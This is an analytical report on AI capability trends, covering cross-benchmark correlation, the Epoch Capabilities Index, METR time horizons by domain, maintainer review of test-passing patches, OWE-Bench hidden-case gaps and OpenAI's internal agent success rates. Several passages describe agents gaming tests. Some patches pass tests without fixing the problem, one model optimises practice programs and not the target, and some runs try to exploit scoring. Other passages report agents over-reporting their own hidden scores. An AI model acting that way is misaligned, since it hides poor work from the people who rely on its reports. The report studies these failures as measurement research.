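NVIDIA reports that policies rank in a similar order on RoboLab, its simulated tabletop benchmark, which provides success rates. On one group of RoboLab tasks, π0 ranked 20th, succeeding in 27 of 420 rollouts (6.4%), while Cosmos3-Edge-Policy ranked 17th, succeeding in 112 (26.7%). GR00T N1.6 succeeded less often (10.0%) than the older π0-FAST (23.3%), so newer policies are not always better. A similar order on real robots would confirm that the field has progressed beyond π0.

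There is too little data from homes to estimate a rate of progress. Physical Intelligence's results involve different chores and models each time, and DYNA's napkin and towel results come from different jobs measured in different ways. Rivière and Denain's review is also ten months old, and the best scores in simulation have changed a great deal since then. To measure a trend, researchers would need to test robots on the same chores every year, in homes that no developer had used for training, and record how many hours the robots worked and how many times a person stepped in.

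## Do the gains in different domains amount to one general trend?

Software agents and robot policies have improved quickly on their benchmarks, and AI models have improved on tests of mathematics, science and computer use. If these gains are one general trend, scores in different domains should rise together at similar rates, and a single underlying ability should predict how a model will do on a test it has never taken.

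### Do scores rise together?

Epoch AI used rank correlation to measure how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation for pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Most 14-year-olds are taller and know more words than most six-year-olds, even though height and vocabulary are different things. Similarly, a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any benchmark. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher between benchmarks that cover a long range of model release dates.

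Rankings change more from test to test among models of the same age. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads the overall index, with GPT-6.2 Astra second. But Astra leads in building interactive 3D scenes and in an early robotics test for language models, where it scores 79 to Fable's 75. Both models are still near the top in all three rankings.

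### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and helped write. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index uses 41 benchmarks. No model has been tested on all of them, but models tested on several provide links between them. The method is item-response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian also applied to METR's data.

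Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = logistic(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the scores alone, without using release dates. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The scale is arbitrary and is set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

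A steady rise in capability can produce a sudden jump on one benchmark and slow progress on another. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about eight before. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, but by a smaller proportion (40%).

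Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points corresponds to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.0 to 4.3 months, close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023. This match isn't independent confirmation, because the rule is based on models with both an ECI score and a METR horizon. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says only that the relationship roughly held when the index launched. Nobody can check it for the strongest models, because METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

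### What a common factor can and cannot predict

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible. The best one explains about half, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using similar models, which may make this common factor look stronger than it is.

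A second, much weaker factor, "Claudiness", favours models that are good at agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude. The post suggests that the common factor may reflect one deep ability that improves performance on everything, or many separate abilities that rise together because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. Claudiness is slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at maths as a result.

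Differences between domains are fairly small, at least for maths and software. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra a general score of 166, with 170 for maths and 164 for software. The six-point gap is about five months of progress at the recent pace. Claude models are stronger at software than at maths, but Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the maths gap may be narrowing.

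These domain scores can't show whether maths is improving faster than software, because Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. It scales its cybersecurity index the same way, using 34 additional benchmarks because the general index contains almost none on that subject.

A bigger problem is that benchmarks cover only some kinds of work. METR points out in its cross-domain study that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. If companies train their models on such tasks, scores could rise across all these benchmarks while performance on other work hardly changed. The common factor would be just as strong, because it is calculated only from the tests researchers chose to include. METR gives management and nursing as examples of occupations whose main skills are mostly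 missing from the benchmarks it studied.

A high ECI score also doesn't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its office. The models with the highest scores could still be the best at this work, so the result doesn't rule out a common factor.

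A better check would be an unusual new test that no developer had trained for. If the ECI predicted how models ranked on it, the case for a deep ability would be stronger. Epoch AI's EBR-bench, which has models play a complex board game repeatedly, could be such a test. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggle to learn from experience on it. Low scores alone could just mean that the game is hard, so the check would be whether models with higher ECI scores also do better at it.

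### How growth rates differ between domains

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons for other domains from nine existing benchmarks. Most benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to work out both a model's horizon and how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR therefore assumed the same rate of decline as on its own tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score.

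The assumed slope greatly affects the estimated horizon. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person an hour and a model solves 75% of them. With METR's usual slope, the model's 50% horizon is about three and a half hours. If success falls half as fast with task length, the horizon is almost 13 hours. When METR tried this shortcut on its own tasks, where it had full data, the horizons were usually within 25% of the original estimates. METR warns of larger errors on other benchmarks.

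| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition maths and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's driver-assistance system | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

METR's own suite was in the middle of the first group, so its fast growth was not unique to its choice of tasks. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are rough, though. For LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Thomas Kwa of METR based them on his own practice for job interviews.

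Visual computer use was far behind. On OSWorld, where agents view a computer's screen and use its mouse and keyboard, people take a median of about 112 seconds per task, according to Epoch AI. A 50-fold difference in horizon is 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years at one doubling every four months. METR also put computer use about two years behind, but it considers this estimate highly uncertain, and OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind in the study.

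Results on the newer OSWorld 2.0 suggest that agents have continued to improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation of its working speed, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These are OpenAI's figures for its own models, and they can't be added to METR's trend without human times for the new tasks, because the 40 minutes are the agent's working time.

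Self-driving doesn't fit the software trend. METR used drivers' records of how far Tesla's system travelled before a person had to take over, and converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If a car runs for 100 minutes on average between interventions, and interventions are equally likely at any moment, its 50% horizon is 100 × ln 2, or about 69 minutes. Tesla's horizon grew by only 0.6 doublings a year, or about 1.5 times. At that rate it would grow about 2.3-fold in two years, while a software horizon that doubles every four months would grow 64-fold.

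Tesla's drivers may use the system mainly where they know it works, which would make the estimated horizon too long. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to check. The slow growth is therefore solid evidence only about Tesla's system.

Time horizons are not useful for some tasks, such as answering questions about videos. Models do only slightly worse on hour-long videos than on short ones, because a question about a long video may still depend on only a few moments. METR also collected results for RLBench, a simulated robot benchmark, using the length of the demonstrations as human time, but did not report a trend for robots in its findings.

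### Is completing long tasks a separate ability?

Time horizons could be growing because models make fewer mistakes on each step, or because they are getting better at something that only long tasks require, such as remembering earlier decisions. That kind of ability might improve at a different rate from per-step accuracy.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose an agent has to make four independent repairs, and it succeeds at each 80% of the time when tested on it separately. It should then complete all four 41% of the time. If it does, the longer task is harder only because there are more chances to fail. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, there must be another problem. They measure the gap as:

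horizon residual = ln(predicted success / actual success)

In this example, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. A residual of zero means that success on the short tasks accounts for the result. A negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it noticed and fixed its own mistakes.

Peng and colleagues ran no new experiments and found no earlier study that had made the full comparison, but two come close. In ChainSWE, agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier edits. These rates count each bug separately, so the drop happened because the agents' earlier edits made later bugs harder to fix, not because they had to get several right in a row.

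The other study, SWE-Milestone, shows a larger drop but is weaker evidence. Agents scored about 80% or more on milestones they attempted separately, while the best score was 38% when they worked continuously on the same code. But even if continuous work made no milestone harder, an agent that completes each one 80% of the time would complete a milestone that depends on three earlier ones only 41% of the time. Failures on earlier milestones might therefore explain much of the drop, depending on how the milestones are connected.

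In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made tasks longer in a controlled way by adding required steps or joining several tasks together. They define a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so an agent's mistakes don't add to it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. Their benchmark, HORIZON, has over 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and they collected more than 3,100 runs.

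In general, success rates changed little at first and then dropped sharply, at a different point in each domain. Agents failed on web tasks after a few added steps, and their performance on robot tasks fell steeply almost immediately. They handled more steps on operating-system and database tasks. If every added step had the same 80% chance of success, the overall rate would fall from 80% to 64% and then 51%, with the biggest drops at the start. A sharp drop later therefore suggests that the later steps were harder for the agents.

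An AI judge attributed a growing share of failures to planning and memory problems as tasks got longer. This could mean that long tasks require a separate ability, but the added steps might also have been harder in themselves. Peng and colleagues point out that HORIZON didn't test the steps separately. The results also come from two 2025 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, so stronger models may cope with longer tasks.

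ChainSWE is the best evidence here that long tasks require more than success on short ones. Neither it nor HORIZON shows whether the gap between performance on short and long tasks is shrinking in newer models. If it is, time horizons could keep growing even without better accuracy on single steps, and nobody could tell from METR's chart whether the growth came from the shrinking gap or from better accuracy.

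### Why software and maths may be ahead

Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the lead in software and maths. A model attempts a problem many times, a scorer marks each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This works best when marking is automatic and accurate, as it can be for code with good tests or a maths problem with a known answer. Nobody can mark thousands of attempts at managing a team in the same way. Epoch AI notes that AI companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning at roughly the time the ECI started rising faster, although that doesn't prove the shift caused the acceleration.

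Automatic marking can't be the whole explanation, because OSWorld also has it, and agents tested on it were still far behind. The benchmark's makers examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of them. The models could often plan the task but couldn't click the right place. METR doubts that inaccurate clicking accounts for the equally short horizons on WebArena, where agents can read a page's structure as text.

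How quickly and safely a system can make repeated attempts also matters. A coding agent can fail thousands of times overnight without hurting anyone. With a self-driving car, it is easy to record when the driver takes over, but each attempt uses a real car on the road, and a mistake can kill someone.

Robotics also lacks a supply of movement data comparable to the enormous supply of text and code that language models learn from. Developers have to record most robot movements themselves, often by having people steer an arm. This shortage would help explain why general language models can plan household chores fairly well while robot policies still miss grasps. It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the lack of data and how much from the difficulty of handling real objects.

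### One trend with different starting points, or several?

The best argument for one trend is that a domain can be far behind and still improve just as fast. In METR's study, time horizons were much shorter for computer use than for software, but they doubled at a similar rate. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. If other domains follow the same pattern, a forecaster could shift the software trend by a few years to predict progress in them.

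But METR had only this one example of a domain with short horizons, and says it doesn't know whether others would catch up or stagnate. It also suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks for abilities that are about to improve, which would make fast growth look more common than it is. Even within the table's first group, a two-month doubling time means 64-fold growth a year, while a six-month one means fourfold growth. Some of that spread is measurement error, but the true rates could also be quite different.

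A single trend is a reasonable approximation for software, maths and science questions with automatic scoring, and probably for computer use. Evidence from Tesla's system suggests a separate, slower trend in self-driving. There is no comparable measurement for robots that handle objects, but the need to collect physical data is a good reason to expect a different pace.

Progress on work that can't be checked automatically is much harder to judge. If the benchmark gains come from a deep general ability, models should improve at this work too, even if nobody trains them for it specifically. If each improvement requires separate investment, progress will depend on whether someone finds a way to train for the work and considers it worth the cost.

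## Does passing an automatic test mean the work is done well?

Passing the hidden tests doesn't show whether another programmer could maintain the code, or whether it works on inputs nobody thought to test. Witkin quotes a similar warning from Kwa and colleagues that METR's own tasks restrict the form of the solution and require less judgment because a computer has to score them. To find out what the tests miss, researchers can ask experts to review work that passed, or run it on cases the agent never saw.

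### What maintainers think of patches that pass

METR first compared automatic tests with human review in August 2025, when its researchers examined one model's patches for 18 tasks and found that code could pass the tests without being fit to merge. The tasks were large, and the human-written patches changed over 500 lines on average. But the sample was small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

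For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, the testing tool pytest and the documentation generator Sphinx) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the automatic scorer. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes were much smaller than those in the first study, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines.

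The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, and METR didn't tell them who had written the patches. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much the verdict depends on the reviewer. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%.

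Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the test-passing patches would not have been merged. The models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic scorer, or 34.9 points lower without the adjustment. These two differences are enough to work out the approximate averages:

| Standard | Average share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The patch passes the automatic scorer | 58% |
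| Maintainers accept it, adjusted for the human patches | 34% |
| Maintainers accept it, unadjusted | 23% |

The maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. The Decoder's headline, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, is easy to misread because the same maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human code.

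Some patches were rejected for code quality, meaning the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others had more serious faults, such as breaking other parts of the program or passing the tests written for the reported problem without properly fixing it. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on almost as many tasks as Sonnet 4.5 (61 against 63), but its code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

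The gap is about as large under a looser standard, which suggests that it isn't due to maintainers being fussy about details. METR asked the maintainers how far each patch had got towards being mergeable, and counted a rating of 80% or more as a success. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. By the same arithmetic as before, just under 60% of the test-passing AI patches did.

METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches, since maintainers would normally require a contributor to include tests. But the maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, because these were already part of their projects, and that would have favoured those patches.

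METR also checked whether the automatic scorer rejects valid work. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the scorer had failed, from 27 tasks, and found valid work for only one task. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 18%, and METR hadn't picked them at random. OpenAI found far more tests that reject correct work, but it audited only the tasks that o3 had trouble with.

The best argument in the agents' defense is that they had no chance to revise. A human contributor usually revises and resubmits code after a maintainer comments on it. The human patches in the study were the final, merged versions, so they had probably benefited from this process. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the style problems.

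That seems right about ability. But someone has to read the first version and write the comments, and an employer who uses an agent pays for that time. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to get a patch to a finished state, which would include the time spent on review.

METR also converted both kinds of score into 50% time horizons, using the benchmark's estimates of how long each task takes an engineer.

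| Model | 50% horizon, automatic scorer | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Sonnet 4.5, the difference is a factor of about six, or nearly a year of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The individual horizons are rough because Verified has few long tasks, so the fitted curves extend beyond the data. The maintainers' column also seems to use their unadjusted decisions, which makes 50% hard to reach if reviewers accept only 68% of code that is good enough to merge.

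### Work that fails outside the cases an agent can test

A maintainer can see from a patch that it will fail on some other input. A benchmark can detect the same weakness by keeping some test cases hidden. In *OWE-Bench*, a November 2026 paper from the data company Mercor, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues measured how much worse agents' work does on hidden cases. The 26 tasks include speeding up database software, designing an electric aircraft, rebuilding machine parts from drawings and identifying the geological faults that caused an earthquake. Agents have 4 to 18 hours per task, and fourteen models attempted each task eight times.

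The tasks have no pass mark. Each begins with a working but mediocre solution, and the score measures how much of the possible improvement the agent achieves:

score = (r − b) / (c − b)

Here r is the agent's result, b is the starting solution's result, and c is an estimate of the best result possible with current technology. Any result worse than b scores zero. An agent that closes half the distance from b to c scores 50%.

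Agents get example cases to test their work on. When they submit it, a separate scorer runs it on hidden cases that they can't query. In the aircraft task, the agent receives a starting design, a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code. It writes its own models of the physics and makes a few practice flights. A simulator then flies the finished design under 34 hidden sets of conditions, with different winds and small variations in how the aircraft is built. Only one of the 112 attempts, by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the ceiling.

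Cole and colleagues use the same formula to score the same submission on the example cases and the hidden cases. They call the difference between the two scores the deployment gap. They could calculate it for 21 of the 26 tasks.

| Domain | Tasks | Average deployment gap |
|---|---|---|
| Physical engineering | 5 | 13.0 points |
| Machine learning | 5 | 15.2 |
| Software engineering | 8 | 20.1 |
| Scientific computing | 3 | 22.4 |
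| All | 21 | 17.6 |

The 95% interval for the overall gap is 16.0 to 19.3 points. On software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every check on the example cases but scored zero on the hidden ones.

The failures are often easy to understand. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up MicroPython, a small version of Python. It sped up the practice programs instead of the software that runs them, and measured its progress only on those programs. In another, Gemini 4 Argon had to write a program that turns drawings into three-dimensional parts. Its best program rebuilt two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on similar hidden parts. For a bracket with a leaning upright, the program produced a short, straight block.

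Deliberate cheating explains little of this. Reviewers found attempts to exploit the scoring in 1.3% of the 2,912 runs, and none of those attempts changed a model's rank.

The gap depends a lot on how much the hidden cases differ from the example cases. It averaged 10.6 points on the nine tasks where both came from the same source, and was at most 3.1 points on five of them. Two other tasks require models that work on new machines or in new regions, and there the gap was 67 to 70 points. On the machine task, every submission scored perfectly on the example data. Without these two tasks, the overall gap falls to about 12 points.

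So an employer can't just subtract 18 points from every benchmark score. Mercor also kept only difficult tasks, rejecting any on which a leading agent averaged two-thirds of the way to the ceiling. And because the scale isn't tied to human results, the gap doesn't show whether a human engineer with the same examples would have done better on the hidden cases.

### Agents' forecasts of their own results

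Unreliable work is easier to cope with if the agent flags it. Cole and colleagues gave each model the logs of its finished runs and asked it to forecast the hidden scores. All 14 models were too optimistic, by 21 points on average. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time. The true score fell within the range in only 55% of runs, below it in 44%, and hardly ever above it.

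The agents expected their scores to drop by only 5.5 points on the hidden cases. Even when an agent knew its exact score on the examples, it overestimated its hidden score by 18.5 points. In half of the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its work wouldn't carry over to other cases, but its forecasts were just as inflated as in the other runs.

An agent's preference for one of its solutions over another is fairly trustworthy, but its claim that the work is ready is not. Choosing whichever of a model's eight attempts did best on the examples raised the hidden score by 6.4 points compared with choosing at random, about half the gain from a perfect choice. Within a single run, the version an agent submitted was on average less than two points below its best one.

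More checking didn't improve the agents' hidden scores. On two tasks, the researchers gave agents another hour and told some of them to validate each change against the example cases. Those agents left their work unchanged much more often, but their hidden scores were 0.1 points lower than the others', a difference well within the margin of error. They were testing on the same limited examples, so they learned little about cases the examples left out.

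Agents also stop for reasons other than the quality of their work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task when told it had eight hours instead of four, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the shorter deadline, it often stopped after about an hour. It seems to have planned around the deadline and stopped while it could still have improved the aircraft.

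### Tasks that people have to grade

OWE-Bench uses better-chosen cases but still relies on automatic scoring. For some work, nobody knows how to write an automatic test. METR included a few such tasks when Kinniment and colleagues updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, one task had models design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who graded the designs considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

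Newsroom America also reports that METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. That rating is hard to reconcile with the METR staff's view that none of the designs was useful. Newsroom America doesn't define the bar, but METR may have set it below usefulness, so that a sensible, clearly explained design could clear it and still not be worth running.

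The graders design evaluations for a living, so they should be able to recognize a good one. But they all work for one organization, and researchers elsewhere might value different ideas. The philosophy result also matters because AI review is an obvious alternative when experts are too slow or expensive, but it is less attractive in fields where models are worse judges than people.

Sayash Kapoor, whose team had an agent publish an iPhone app, called METR's more creative evaluations a welcome change. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

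### Is the gap closing?

Better tests can make passing a more reliable sign of good work. Hidden cases like those in OWE-Bench catch solutions that work only on the examples. Experts still have to judge whether working code is too hard to maintain and whether a proposed evaluation is worth running, because hidden cases don't test for either.

In METR's data, the gap between the automatic scorer and the maintainers appears to widen over time. The models' adjusted scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their automatic scores. But the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points, so the true difference could be zero. It also depends on which models and projects you include:

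| Data included | How much more slowly the maintainers' scores rose, per year |
|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 points |
| Without GPT-5, adjusted | 4.1 |
| Only Sphinx, adjusted | 21.4 |
| Only pytest, adjusted | 23.7 |
| Only scikit-learn, adjusted | −12.1 (they rose faster) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 |

METR treats this as weak evidence, and the gap can also widen without passing patches getting any worse. Suppose maintainers always accept 40% of the patches that pass. If the share that passes rises from 50% to 75%, the share of all patches they accept rises from 20% to 30%, and the gap grows from 30 points to 45. METR's figures are similar. They imply that automatic scores rose by about 28 points a year and unadjusted acceptance by about 13, both increases of roughly half. The quality of a typical passing patch may well have stayed about the same. The newest model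 in the study dates from September 2025, so the results don't cover the models of 2026.

OWE-Bench is more recent but covers only one point in time. Its leading models are clearly getting better on cases they haven't seen. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6% on these hidden cases, compared with 29.1% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Part of this difference comes from the choice of tasks, because Fable 5.1 was one of the four models that Mercor used to filter out easy ones. The deployment gap doesn't seem to disappear in stronger models. The three best would have averaged 64% on the example cases but got 48% on the hidden ones. That 16-point drop is close to the average for all 14 models.

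Almost the only evidence about work that only people can grade is METR's report that models moved from clearly below its bar to just above it in a year. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts are seeing better work, but so far there is no good evidence that its quality is catching up with the test scores.

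## How well do agents complete real, open-ended work?

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their daily work to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often these agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

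Benchmark designers choose tasks that a computer can score. These tasks came from researchers who needed the result, and success depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
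| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The rates for technical questions and for environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

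The top and bottom rows of the table are 54 points apart, while the two length groups in October differ by only 11. For a researcher deciding whether to delegate a task, the type of work is therefore a better guide than whether it would take three hours or six. An agent that monitors a training run mostly watches for crashes and odd readings. Code for serving models has to fit into a large existing system and run fast, so there are many more ways to get it wrong.

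### How OpenAI estimates success and task length

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) used an AI agent to classify the researchers' sessions and look for evidence of whether each task had succeeded. Nobody timed people on these tasks, so OpenAI used an estimate of how long a person would have taken as a stand-in for difficulty. The analysis excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome, and the monthly chart left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the two reports' figures don't form one series.

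Excluding uncertain outcomes matters a great deal for open-ended work, because the success rates then probably describe the more checkable part of what researchers delegate. The outcome is clear when a researcher asks for a bug fix and the program then runs, but a session spent on ideas about why a model reasons badly may end without any sign of whether the answer was good.

The September report also claims that OpenAI has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could fit this description and still fail often. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An intervention could be a one-line answer to a question or a rescue from a dead end, which would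 take very different amounts of the researcher's time.

Part of the rise since March may come from researchers delegating different tasks, as OpenAI warns. Suppose agents had always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If researchers had delegated only serving-code tasks in March, and monitoring tasks had replaced 39% of them by October, the overall success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

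A shift that large is unlikely, but there was some movement in this direction. Monitoring and technical help had the highest success rates in the table, and OpenAI also highlighted them for their growth in agent use between January and August. But researchers were also delegating more high-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. OpenAI could separate the effect of changes in the agents from that of changes in the tasks by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks from March.

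### From two success rates to a time horizon

METR's logistic curve can turn these rates into a rough time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour group is 2.8 hours and that of the four-to-eight-hour group is 5.7 hours, one doubling longer. In October, the success rate was 46% in the shorter group and 35% in the longer one. In log-odds, that is a drop from −0.16 to −0.62, so the slope of the curve is 0.46 per doubling.

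With a slope of 0.46, success rises from 46% to 50% when the task is 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35, doublings shorter than 2.8 hours, which gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. Reaching 80% success requires halving the length three more times, to 16 minutes. The same calculation for March uses a steeper slope of 0.69.

| Two-point estimate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
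| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to the 131-day doubling time METR found for models since 2023. The 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double at its current rate.

The 80% result is fragile. A curve with two adjustable numbers can always fit two points, so the fit doesn't test whether the curve has the right shape. The 16-minute estimate also lies more than three doublings below the middle of the shorter group. Rounding in the published percentages matters too. October rates of 46.5% and 34.5% would give an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, while 45.5% and 35.5% would give just over 12. March's could be anywhere from nine to 17 minutes. The 80% horizon could therefore have more than doubled or shrunk by a quarter. Rounding affects the 50% horizon much less, and it grew by a factor of between 2.2 and 3.3.

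Success rates on shorter tasks would be a better check. The closest thing to one is Naam's estimate in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. But Naam first raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. Without that adjustment, OpenAI's data give a lower figure, so the two-point estimate may be slightly too high.

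The flatter slope in October has several possible causes. Agents may have improved most on long tasks while still failing unpredictably on short ones. Researchers may also have delegated more work like monitoring, which can take a person hours without being difficult. Errors in the estimated task times would also flatten the slope, because they put some easy tasks in the long group and some hard ones in the short group.

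### Google's data and the gap that Naam found

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam reads it as showing an 80% horizon of about nine minutes for tasks inside the company. The chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend. The difference from OpenAI's 16 minutes could come from the tasks or the method as easily as from the models.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led". This share was 26% in August, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Claude "led" a task if it could do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervised. No task that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. Naam criticizes Anthropic for publishing less detailed data than OpenAI.

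Naam compares the company data with what benchmarks would predict, using the rule of thumb that links scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to METR's 80% horizons. The predicted horizon is about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times his figure. The original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known 2025 forecast of very fast progress, gives horizons more than 100 times too long. Naam concludes that charts of such horizons badly mislead people about what AI can do in real work, and that the error is growing.

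Some of the gap comes from extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his OpenAI figure and 27 times his Google figure, so a large gap would remain even without the ECI rule.

The human times behind the two scales also differ. Kwa and colleagues timed people who were new to each task, while OpenAI's researchers work on systems they know. In METR's small test on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and Naam accepts that the difference could be as much as tenfold. If OpenAI's and Google's figures reflect how long their own staff would take, dividing by 5 to 18 reduces the 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold and the 41-fold gap to about two- to eightfold. But it isn't clear whether the AI classifier's estimates of "human time" are for experienced staff or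 newcomers. If they are for newcomers, this correction doesn't apply.

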